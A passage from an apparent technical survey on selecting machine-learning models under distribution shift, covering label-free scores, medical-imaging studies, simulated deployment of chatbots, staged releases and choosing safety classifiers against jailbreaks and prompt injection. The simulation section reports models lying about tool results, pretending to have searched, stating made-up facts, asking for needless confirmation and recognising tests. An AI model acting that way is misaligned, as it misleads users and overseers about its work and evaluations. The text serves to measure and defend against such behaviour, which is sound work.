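| Satellite images | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 4 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Tumour images from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 | 2 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 1 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0 |
| CheXpert, worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.75 | 1 |

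Agreement exceeded 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, thresholded confidence on 19 and difference of confidences on five. Difference of confidences may have done poorly partly because Yu and colleagues describe using the change in confidence alone. Guillory and colleagues add that change to the source accuracy, which contains much of the information about which model is better.

Most methods worked on the artificial distortions often used in earlier tests but failed on the three datasets with strong shortcuts. Yu and colleagues attribute the failures to confident mistakes, such as calling blond men "not blond". To check whether small groups were the problem, they ranked models separately on each of seven kinds of object in a dataset without such shortcuts. The average correlation for the five methods tested stayed between 0.64 and 0.79. Confidence optimal transport had correlations of −0.92 on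 CelebA and −0.96 on Waterbirds, probably because each target contained only one class.

A method with a high correlation across all the models may still fail to pick the best one. When Yu and colleagues tested thresholded confidence on two of the new-background targets, the correlation was 0.95 across all models but 0.46 among the ten models with the highest scores. Conversely, another method had a correlation of only 0.42 on a set of difficult photographs, but 82% of the models it placed in the top tenth belonged there.

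The ten methods do not include ranking models by source accuracy, which takes no extra work. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, source accuracy alone predicts the order of the models almost perfectly, so a correlation of 0.99 there is not evidence that using deployment inputs improved the choice. Yu and colleagues' results are more useful for identifying where label-free scores fail than for estimating how much a developer gains by using them.

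### Two tests in medical imaging

Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, measured how much performance is lost by choosing a model without labels. They trained classifiers with ten methods that adapt a model to unlabelled images from a new source, producing more than 80,000 checkpoints, and tested 13 label-free scores for choosing among them. The study covered brain scans, chest X-rays and eye images in 11 scenarios, such as a change of hospital or patient age.

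Good models were usually available. The best checkpoint in each scenario had an average balanced accuracy of 84.5%, compared with 87.5% for models trained on labelled target images. But the checkpoint selected by the best of the 13 scores was on average 6.4 points worse than the best available, and 10.6 points worse in one scenario. These gaps are optimistic, because Xiong and colleagues used target labels to identify the best score for each scenario, whereas a developer would have to choose a score in advance.

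No score worked consistently. On the same pair of datasets, one score had a rank correlation with true accuracy of 0.88 for checkpoints from one adaptation method and −0.42 for those from another. Comparing checkpoints from different adaptation methods was harder. In one brain-scan scenario, source error had a correlation of 0.57 with target accuracy, in the intended direction, within a single method. The correlation fell to −0.04 when Xiong and colleagues pooled the highest-scoring checkpoints from all the methods. A developer should therefore be especially cautious about using these scores to compare models trained in different ways.

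More complicated scores also had little advantage over source error in that scenario. The best score selected a model with 85.7% accuracy and source error selected one with 84.4%, while the best available model had 93.2%. Some of the selected models were worse than models trained without adaptation. For example, a score that measures the confidence and variety of predictions selected a checkpoint with 76.2% accuracy from one adaptation method, but one with 84.2% from ordinary training.

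A developer can average the predictions of the models that the different scores select, instead of relying on one score. This gave an average accuracy of 78.0%, compared with 78.2% for the best single score chosen with hindsight. However, it requires running many models on every image, and it can fail when the scores select bad models. In one chest X-ray scenario, it gave 55.1%, compared with 74.9% for the best single score. Choosing the checkpoint that was most accurate on a small labelled sample from the target did slightly better overall, with an average of 79.5%. The sample was 25 brain scans, or 5% of the target validation images for the other tasks.

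Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026), in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, did compare their score with source accuracy. They ranked six pretrained models for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays from a Spanish collection, PadChest, using labelled images from three other collections. Their score, based on an earlier method called SUDO, tests whether each model separates the two classes:

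1. Divide the target images into groups according to the model's predicted probability of pneumonia.
2. Label every image in a group as healthy, and train a small classifier on these images and known pneumonia cases from the source.
3. Label the same group as pneumonia, and train a second classifier on these images and known healthy cases.
4. Test both classifiers on held-out source images.

The first classifier does much better than the second when a group contains mostly healthy patients, but they do about equally well when the group is mixed. Large differences across the groups therefore suggest that the model separates healthy from sick patients. The score combines these differences.

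The table gives the rank correlation with true target performance when the researchers trained a small classifier on top of each pretrained model. The baseline ranks models by AUC on held-out source images. AUC is the chance that a model gives a random sick patient a higher predicted probability of disease than a random healthy one.

| Source collection | Held-out source images | Label-free score | Source AUC |
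|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | about 7,500 | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 954 | 0.943 | 0.829 |
| CheXpert | 113 | 0.943 | 0.943 |

With six models, a correlation of 0.943 means that two adjacent models in the ranking are swapped, so these differences reflect very few ranking mistakes. Without the extra training, source AUC was better for MIMIC-CXR and NIH, and the label-free score was better for CheXpert.

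The label-free score had a clearer advantage over source AUC when labelled source images were scarce. Larrea and colleagues repeatedly drew small samples of the held-out images. With 100 images from the NIH collection, the average correlation was 0.91 for the score and 0.75 for source AUC. With 50 images from MIMIC-CXR, it was 0.68 for the score and 0.61 for source AUC. The score still used the full set of labelled training images, so it relied on more than 50 labels in total.

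The experiment also avoided the change in prevalence that a hospital would face, because Larrea and colleagues used target labels to make pneumonia as common in the target sample as in the source. They describe this as an experimental control that the method does not need, but the results don't show how well the score works when prevalence changes. The results also come from only one disease and one target collection. They give a hospital with thousands of labelled source images little reason to replace source AUC with the label-free score, though a hospital with about a hundred has more reason to calculate both.

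## Replaying earlier traffic, buying a few labels and releasing in stages

A developer who is replacing a deployed model can learn the deployment mix from the old model's traffic instead of relying on a product plan. Labeling a few of those requests shows which candidate handles the traffic better. A gradual release then tests the choice on some users before all of them depend on it. These steps take more work than the calculations in the earlier sections but require fewer assumptions.

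### Deployment Simulation

The most direct way to use old traffic is to run the candidates on it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, developed a method for doing this with OpenAI's chatbots in 2026. To forecast how a candidate will behave, the developer:

1. picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keeps each conversation up to that message;
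2. has the candidate write the next reply in place of the original one;
3. searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking;
4. uses another model, the grader, to measure how often each known kind of misbehaviour occurs, and takes that rate as the forecast;
5. runs the same grader on real traffic after the release and compares the results with the forecast.

The method replaces only one reply per conversation, so it doesn't show how users would respond to the candidate. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

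Safety tests often use prompts written or chosen to be difficult. These can show what a model does under pressure, but not how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. Models can also recognise many tests, and may behave differently when they do. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real traffic, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but at least 98.9% of the examples in each group of traditional tests.

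The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about a tool's results. Williams and colleagues excluded business customers, people who don't allow OpenAI to use their data, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply only to part of OpenAI's traffic.

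### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. They looked at nine kinds of prohibited content over three releases, which gave 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes and the existing test predicted seven. Three of the existing test's six misses concerned extremist content, where its score stayed at zero and so gave no direction. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation predicted 20 directions correctly and the existing test 16.

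The forecast rates also tracked the actual rates, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of release and misbehaviour. A high correlation is easier to achieve here because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

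The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues finalized these forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at its real rates. The forecasts for the earlier releases were retrospective.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
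| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very good. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast rate was 21 times too low, and the real rate tripled when it was forecast to fall.

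Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would keep GPT-5.2's rates (p = 0.66). Many rates hardly changed, so the old rate was a good forecast for them. The simulation had the lower error for eight of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine.

This result matters more for forecasting than for choosing between models. The old rate gives every new candidate the same forecast, so it can't show which is better. Replaying the same conversations with each candidate can, and a replay error that changes all their rates by the same factor doesn't affect their ranking. But Williams and colleagues tested forecasts for successive releases, not choices among several candidates for one release, so nobody knows how often the method would select the best one.

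OpenAI has since used the method to compare two models on agent tasks. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still compares its models on difficult requests from real traffic and on attacks by human testers.

### Changed traffic and imperfect replay

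A forecast can be wrong because users send different messages after the release, or because the replay differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and on older ones from GPT-5.2's deployment. If GPT-5.4 behaves differently in the replay of its own conversations than it did in deployment, the replay must be the cause. Any difference between the two replays must come from the traffic.

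In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves in 30 of 100,000 real replies, 10 of 100,000 replays of its own traffic, and 8 of 100,000 replays of the old traffic. The forecast from old traffic is too low by a factor of 3.75, of which imperfect replay accounts for a factor of 3 (30/10) and changed traffic for a factor of 1.25 (10/8). The two errors can also partly cancel, so a forecast can be accurate even if the replay was unrealistic.

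For GPT-5.4, imperfect replay caused most of the largest errors. With perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the replay software and the real product's, which they have since fixed. But these releases were similar products with similar users. A new feature that attracts new kinds of request could make changed traffic a larger problem than imperfect replay.

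Replay is hardest for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. A candidate can't safely edit live files or send real messages during a test, so Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees' use of Codex. The simulator had access to the original run, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. A judge model was then given pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5% when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

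### Public conversations and rare behaviours

A developer without earlier traffic, or an outside auditor, can replay public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024 of chats that people agreed to share when they received free access to older OpenAI models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI traffic. The replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than guessing but too unreliable to decide a close choice. Predictions may be less accurate for other companies' models, because WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's.

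Comparing models on rare misbehaviour requires very large samples. Suppose two candidates misbehave in 10 and 15 of every 100,000 replies. With 200,000 replays each, the developer expects 20 and 30 cases, a difference of 10 with a standard error of about 7. With a million replays each, the expected difference is 50 with a standard error of about 16, which is enough to tell the candidates apart.

OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a million replays have only about a 10% chance of containing a case. The developer can replay more of the conversations where failures seem likely and correct for the skewed sample with importance weights, but that doesn't help with failures that no old conversation would trigger. Recorded attacks have a similar limitation as a test of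 a monitor, since real attackers can adapt to it.

### How much past data to use

Old traffic becomes less representative over time, but using only the latest week leaves few examples. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period and later concluded that recent traffic might have been better. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Changes to the model's instructions during the deployment may have caused some of this variation.

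The trade-off is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a model's error is about 10% and has been rising by half a percentage point a week, and the developer gets 100 labelled examples each week. Averaging over a longer window reduces the random error but includes weeks when the model's error was lower:

| Window | Bias | Standard error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0 | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
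| 4 weeks | 0.75 points | 1.5 points | 1.7 points |
| 9 weeks | 2.0 points | 1.0 point | 2.2 points |
| 16 weeks | 3.75 points | 0.75 points | 3.8 points |

A window of four or five weeks is best here, but the developer usually doesn't know how fast the error is changing. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, give a method that chooses the window from the data. For a window of the last k periods, with high probability,

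|average over the window − current value| ≤ bias_k + noise_k,

where bias_k is the largest difference between the current value and the value in any period of the window. The noise term is roughly

noise_k = σ√(2 log(2/δ) / n) + 2M log(2/δ) / (3n),

where n is the number of examples in the window, σ is the standard deviation of their losses, M is the range of possible losses, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The developer can estimate the noise from the data but can't observe the bias. Han and colleagues estimate it by comparing each window with every shorter one:

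estimated bias_k = the largest value, over shorter windows i, of |average_k − average_i| − noise_k − noise_i,

or zero if this is negative. The method then chooses the window with the lowest sum of estimated bias and noise.

Suppose the average error is 10% over the last four weeks, with a noise term of 2 points, and 5% over the last 16 weeks, with a noise term of 1 point. The averages differ by 5 points, and noise can explain only 3 of them, so the longer window has an estimated bias of 2 points. Adding its noise term gives a total of 3. If the shorter window shows no sign of bias, its total is 2, and the method chooses it. Han and colleagues prove that the resulting error is within a constant and a logarithmic factor of the best that any window could guarantee.

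To compare two models, the developer applies the same method to the difference between their losses on each example. This often allows a longer window, because a change that raises both models' losses by the same amount leaves the difference unaffected. With more than two candidates, Han and colleagues use a knockout tournament, which requires m − 1 comparisons for m candidates. Their guarantee for the tournament covers numerical predictions where the relation between inputs and outcomes changes but the mix of inputs stays the same.

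Han and colleagues compared the tournament with fixed windows on two real datasets. In the first, the models estimated each week's share of deep-learning papers among 118,883 machine-learning papers. In the second, they predicted Dubai apartment prices from 16 years of sales, with one period per month. Lower figures are better, and the two columns use different scales.

| Validation window | Paper topics | Apartment prices |
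|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 1 period | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 periods | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 periods | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 periods | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 periods | 1.9 | 0.095 |

The adaptive method was not the best on either dataset, and a fixed window of 16 periods did as well on both. The adaptive method's advantage is that it avoids the poor results of a badly chosen window. However, it doesn't account for seasons. Before the American tax deadline, traffic from last April may be more useful than traffic from March, but the method can only use the April data by including every month since.

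### Labelling the inputs on which the candidates disagree

The developer can often choose which inputs to label, and only those on which two candidates disagree help to show which is more accurate.

Suppose candidates F and G give the same answer on 940 of 1,000 recent inputs. On the other 60, F is right 35 times, G is right 20 times, and both are wrong five times. F's accuracy is therefore 1.5 percentage points higher, whatever the correct labels are for the 940. If the developer can afford 20 labels and uses them on inputs chosen at random from the 60 disagreements, F gets more right than G about 93% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. If the 20 inputs are chosen at random from all 1,000, that falls to about 60%, because the sample contains only about one disagreement on average.

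Labels on only the disagreements don't show how accurate the winner is overall. F is right on only 58% of the disagreements, but it may be right on nearly all the other inputs. A developer who also needs to know whether F is good enough to release should label a separate random sample.

With many candidates, some disagreements are more informative than others. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) proposes Model Selector, which keeps a running probability that each candidate is the best. All candidates start with the same probability. After each label, the method multiplies a candidate's probability by 1 − ε if its answer was right and by ε if it was wrong, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. It then selects the example whose label should most reduce the remaining uncertainty about which candidate is best. It needs only the candidates' answers,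 not their confidence scores.

For example, with three candidates and ε = 0.4, a label showing that only the third was right changes the probabilities from one third each to 29%, 29% and 43%. If all three had given the same answer, the probabilities would have stayed the same, because each would have been multiplied by the same number. With ε = 0.1, the third candidate's probability would jump to 82% after a single label. Okanovic and colleagues found that such large steps can make the method settle on a candidate too early. They choose ε without labels, by treating the candidates' most common answers as correct and finding the value that works best.

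In tests on 18 collections containing more than 1,500 models in total, Model Selector needed up to 94% fewer labels than the best competing method to find the best model. To find a model within one percentage point of the best, it needed up to 72% fewer, with a median reduction of about 43%. On three collections it needed more labels than the best competitor. One of these was the Drift dataset, on which the models' performance had changed greatly since training. There the method set ε to 0.5, which gives right and wrong answers the same weight and makes the method equivalent to choosing examples to label at random.

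CODA, Kay and colleagues' method, also uses the kinds of mistakes each candidate makes. It first estimates a confusion matrix for each candidate by treating the candidates' combined predictions as the correct labels, then corrects these matrices as real labels arrive. If a candidate has mistaken wolves for dogs several times, CODA lowers its estimate of that candidate's accuracy on all wolves, including unlabeled ones.

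Kay and colleagues compared CODA with five other methods, including Model Selector, by adding up the regret of each method's current choice over the first 100 labels. CODA had the lowest total on 18 of 26 tasks. More than 80% of the time, it needed fewer than 100 labels to find a model within one point of the best.

However, CODA's total regret was 2.3 times that of random labelling on toxic comments and 6.1 times on a grammar test. In both cases, one class was much more common than the other, and CODA assumed the classes were more balanced. On the grammar test, it came to prefer a model that gave the same answer for every sentence. A developer whose important class is rare should therefore compare CODA's choice with the results on a random sample. CODA's starting point may also be misleading if most candidates rely on the same shortcut.

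### Shadow running and staged release

In shadow running, the candidate receives copies of live inputs, but users see only the current model's replies. This tests the candidate on today's traffic with the real product's software, so it avoids two causes of error in replay. It can also reveal practical problems, such as slow replies at busy times. But users never react to the candidate's replies, and an agent that sends messages or changes files can't act on its decisions without affecting the outside world.

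In a staged release, the candidate model serves a small share of users first, called a canary release, then a larger share if nothing goes wrong. Random selection matters because employees and volunteers may use the product differently from everyone else. The developer can then run an A/B test, which compares the new model's users with those still on the old one. Both groups experience the same news, seasons and faults, so a difference between them is more informative about the model than a change since last month.

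The size of each stage determines what it can detect. Suppose 2% of users complain about the old model and the first stage gives the new one to 2,000 users. The new complaint rate has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so a rise to 3% would probably be visible. Detecting a rise to 2.2% with 80% probability would take about 40,000 users, even with a much larger comparison group. The first stage can therefore rule out a serious problem, but a first week with no visible rise in complaints is only weak evidence against small or rare harms.

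### When to stop a release

Before the release, the developer should decide which results would stop it, who can stop it, and how to restore the old model. Otherwise, people who want the release to succeed may explain away a bad result.

Checking the results repeatedly also increases the chance of a false alarm. If two models are equally good, a single test at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of finding a difference. With five such tests, evenly spaced during the release, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) mentions two standard corrections for tests that collect data in stages. With five checks, Pocock's method uses a threshold of about 1.6% each time, while the O'Brien–Fleming method starts at about 0.0005% and ends at about 4%.

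Pocock's method is usually better for detecting harm, since it can stop a bad release early. The O'Brien–Fleming method suits the decision to declare the new model better, because the developer can wait to make it. A developer can use both, one for each decision. A single confirmed case of severe harm may be reason enough to stop the release without a statistical test.

### Testing for a drop in accuracy without labels

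After the release, inputs arrive immediately but correct labels may take weeks. Pouget and colleagues designed the suitability filter to test whether a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled inputs is more than an agreed margin below its accuracy on the test data. The developer:

1. trains a simple model on labelled source data to predict, from measures of the classifier's confidence, whether each answer is right;
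2. uses it to estimate the classifier's accuracy on the test data and on the new inputs;
3. tests whether the estimated drop is clearly smaller than the margin.

The suitability filter starts from the assumption that accuracy has fallen too far, and returns "suitable" only if the data contradict this. With too few inputs, it returns "inconclusive". In an ordinary test, a small sample usually leads to the conclusion that all is well, because the test assumes that nothing has changed.

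Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 trials on satellite images, with a margin of zero. The filter never returned "suitable" in the about 8,400 trials where accuracy was more than 3 points lower on the new images than on the test images. When accuracy was more than 3 points higher on the new images, it returned "suitable" at least 80% of the time.

The filter relies on the classifier's confidence, so it can miss confident mistakes like those caused by shortcuts. Pouget and colleagues designed it for covariate shift only, and it assumes that users are not trying to deceive it. It also tests average accuracy, which can stay the same while a small group's results get much worse.

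A small labelled sample from the new users can correct part of the error. Suppose the margin is 2 points, and the estimated accuracy is 1 point too high on the test data and 4 points too high on the new inputs. The corrected margin is 2 + 1 − 4 = −1 point, so the developer can conclude that the true drop is within 2 points only if the estimated accuracy is at least 1 point higher on the new inputs than on the test data.

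### Separating a change in users from a fault in the data

Accuracy can drop even when the developer chose the right model, because the users have changed or because part of the system that supplies the model's inputs has broken. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* uses the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening suddenly falls, subscribers may have lost interest, or the system may have failed to match some of them with their listening history and recorded zeros instead.

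Importance weighting can't distinguish these cases. In one experiment, when subscribers' behaviour had really changed, its estimate of the F1 score was off by 0.01 on average. When half the records had false zeros, it was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 error from assuming nothing had changed. It gave more weight to past subscribers who really had stopped listening, although many people with false zeros were still active.

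The study's own method uses logs that record such faults. It introduces the same fault into old data with known labels, for example by setting the listening figures to zero at the same rate. It then weights the old data to resemble the current users, using only features that the fault didn't affect, and measures the model's performance. The developer can also repeat the calculation without the fault to estimate how much a repair would help.

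With missing data in the music example, the method's accuracy estimates were off by 3.0 points on average, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. But for the F1 score of a model that predicts loan defaults, assuming no change gave the smallest error when data was missing. The researchers introduced all the faults themselves, so the benefit could be smaller with real faults that nobody logs.

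Estimating how much each repair would help can keep a developer from fixing the wrong problem or replacing a good model. In a 12-week simulation of the music service with five faults, the most useful repair in one week was to a table of payment types. A failure to load user profiles affected many records that week, but fixing it would have helped little. In another week, correcting out-of-date listening figures would have lowered the F1 score.

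The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled for reasons that the logs didn't show. Labels took 37 days to arrive, so a developer who waited for them would have learned of the fall more than a month later.

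## Choosing a safety classifier

A safety classifier flags harmful requests to an AI system or harmful replies from it. These are usually rare, and missing one has very different consequences from a false alarm. The developer also has to set a threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a request or reply, so each candidate is a classifier paired with a threshold.

The error rate is a poor basis for choosing a safety classifier, because the classifier with the lowest error rate may be one that never flags anything. If one input in 1,000 is harmful, such a classifier has an error rate of 0.1%. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful inputs and flags 1% of harmless ones has an error rate of about 1%.

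### Weighing false alarms against misses

A better measure is the expected cost per input:

(1 − π) · c_FP · FPR + π · c_miss · miss rate,

where π is the prevalence, c_FP is the cost of a false alarm, c_miss is the cost of a miss, and FPR is the false-positive rate. Suppose classifier B raises more false alarms than classifier A but misses fewer harmful inputs. B then has the lower expected cost if

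c_miss / c_FP > [(1 − π) / π] × [(FPR_B − FPR_A) / (miss_A − miss_B)].

The developer only has to judge whether one miss is worse than a certain number of false alarms, not how bad either mistake is on its own. That number depends heavily on the prevalence, π. The factor (1 − π)/π is 99 when 1% of inputs are harmful and 9,999 when 0.01% are, so false alarms matter more when harm is rarer.

The damage from a false alarm also depends on what happens after the flag. It is small if the input only goes to a slower check, and larger if a programmer's session ends. Misses differ too, since help with a phishing email usually does less damage than help with an attack on a power plant. A developer can estimate the prevalence, miss rate and damage per miss separately for each kind of harm, then add up the expected damage.

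### Google DeepMind's study of probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) compared classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Some were language models prompted to give a verdict. Others were probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Gemini computes its activations anyway, so a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a separate language model.

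The study tested the classifiers on inputs unlike those used to build them. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and a few multi-turn conversations, and set the thresholds on short attacks and short harmless prompts unrelated to coding. In the test, the short harmless prompts were all about coding. The other test sets included known jailbreaks, attacks rewritten as stories, and prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

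The table gives some of the results. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, here a probe, to improve its score. The rolling-attention probe takes the highest average score over any ten consecutive tokens, while the plain attention probe averages over the whole prompt.

| Classifier | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Misses, short attacks | Misses, long attacks | Misses, multi-turn attacks | Misses, rewritten attacks |
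|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.01% | 13.42% | 20.85% | 33.87% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 0.1% | 1.72% | 9.74% | 4.76% | 32.05% | 27.61% |
| Rolling-attention probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 42.46% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 43.39% |

No classifier was best on every distribution, and results on short prompts can be a very poor guide to results on long ones. The attention probe performed similarly to AlphaEvolve's probe on short prompts but missed 88% of the attacks placed in long prompts. AlphaEvolve's probe had some advantage on long prompts because the search that designed it used them to score its attempts.

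On short prompts, Flash misses fewer attacks than AlphaEvolve's probe but raises more false alarms. By the inequality above, when 1% of prompts are attacks, Flash is the better choice only if a miss is worse than about 17 false alarms. When 0.01% are attacks, a miss has to be worse than about 1,700. Kramár and colleagues do not make this calculation.

These break-even figures are rough. An appendix gives Flash's false-positive rate as 0.25% instead of 0.3%, which lowers the break-even figures to about 13 and 1,300. The miss rates match 42 misses by AlphaEvolve's probe and 37 by Flash on a test set of 431 attacks. A difference of five could easily be chance, so Flash may not actually miss fewer short attacks. The difference in false alarms is better established, because the test included about 33,000 harmless short prompts.

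The two classifiers' ranking reverses on long prompts, where AlphaEvolve's probe misses fewer attacks but produces more than twice as many false positives. Its overall false-positive rate is lower only if long prompts make up less than roughly 15% of harmless traffic. Few products receive that many long prompts, but a coding assistant that reads whole repositories might.

The developer may be able to use both classifiers. Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the rest to Flash. With about 8% of inputs going to Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide.

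### How weights and thresholds change the ranking

Kramár and colleagues combined the results into a single weighted error. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, misses had 5, and false alarms on harmless questions about security had 2. They also used these weights to set each probe's threshold.

Such weights contain a hidden assumption about how common harmful inputs are and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A weight of 50 on a set of ordinary prompts and 5 on a set of attacks is right if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm and 1% of inputs are harmful. The same weights are also right if a miss is 1,000 times as bad and 0.01% of inputs are harmful.

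In an earlier version of the study, Kramár and colleagues gave misses a weight of 1, which they later raised because it led to very high miss rates. With the earlier weight, Flash falls from first place to eighth, and the probe that ranks seventh under the final weights comes first. Flash's error rates are the same in both rankings because it only answers yes or no and has no threshold to adjust. The probes' thresholds did change, so AlphaEvolve's probe, for example, missed 9.74% of short attacks with the final weights and 23.67% with the earlier ones. A developer should therefore choose a range for the prevalence and the cost ratio before looking at the ranking.

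Validation data helped only a little in choosing among copies of the same probe. Kramár and colleagues trained 100 copies of each design with different random seeds and kept the copy with the lowest validation error. Over ten designs, the chosen copy's weighted test error was on average 0.8 percentage points lower than the median copy's. Choosing with the test data would have widened that gap to about 2.1 points. For one design, the chosen copy was slightly worse than the median. The design mattered more than the seed, since the median copy's error ranged from about 3% to 8% across designs.

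### Limiting false alarms before using the worst case

A developer who doesn't know which attacks to expect may want the classifier with the lowest worst-case miss rate. In the Gemini study, that classifier is a probe that scores each prompt by its most suspicious tokens. It missed no more than 8.35% of any set of attacks, but it also flagged 44% of long harmless prompts and 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

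The rule works better after the developer sets a limit on false alarms. If the limit is 1% on both short and long ordinary prompts, the rule selects Flash, whose worst miss rate is 20.65%. The next best classifier within the limit is Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 33.87%.

Worst-case selection is therefore reasonable for a safety classifier if the limit is applied first and every set of attacks is large enough to keep sampling error small. Some sets in the study were too small for a strict limit. The false-positive rates for multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that a single conversation changed a rate by 1.6 percentage points.

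### What unlabelled traffic shows about rare harms

The label-shift formula, which estimates prevalence from the share of inputs that a classifier flags, is unreliable when harm is rare. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful inputs, falsely flags 1% of harmless ones, and flags 1.05% of traffic. The formula gives a prevalence of 0.056%. But if the true false-positive rate is 0.9%, the formula gives 0.17%, three times as high. If the rate is 1.1%, the estimate is negative.

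More traffic does not solve this, because the error comes from the estimate of the false-positive rate. To measure a rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, the developer would need about a million known-harmless inputs from the same distribution as the traffic.

If a miss is as bad as 200 false alarms, Flash has a lower expected loss than AlphaEvolve's probe on short prompts when the prevalence is above about 0.09%. Someone who estimates the prevalence at 0.056% would therefore choose the probe, while someone who estimates it at 0.17% would choose Flash. This makes the label-shift correction unusable for rare harms, even when its assumption about the classes holds.

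Labelling some of the flagged inputs works much better. In the example, about 5% of flagged inputs are harmful if the prevalence is 0.056%, and about 14% if it is 0.17%. A random sample of 200 flagged inputs would contain about 10 harmful ones in the first case and 29 in the second. The developer can then estimate the prevalence without knowing the false-positive rate, by multiplying the harmful share of flagged inputs by the share of traffic flagged and dividing by the 90% catch rate.

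Unlabelled traffic is much better for estimating the false-positive rate. When harm is rare, the share of traffic flagged is close to the false-positive rate and can exceed it by at most the prevalence of harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's system for blocking jailbreaks refused 0.05% of production traffic, so wrongful refusals made up at most 0.05% of that traffic. The figure doesn't measure how many harmful requests the system missed, since a system that refused nothing would have a refusal rate of zero.

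A developer can run every candidate in shadow mode on the same traffic and compare the share of it that each one flags. Comparing refusal rates between companies is less useful, because their users and rules differ.

### Leaving out whole datasets

Traffic contains too few attacks to measure miss rates, so developers usually rely on collections of known attacks. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested how well results on such collections carry over to new collections, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. The prompts included ordinary prompts, harmful requests, jailbreaks, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read.

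Fomin trained probes on the activations of four language models and compared two validation methods. Ordinary cross-validation held out some prompts from every dataset, while leave-one-domain-out validation held out one whole dataset at a time. The table gives the AUC for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

| Language model | Prompts held out | Whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
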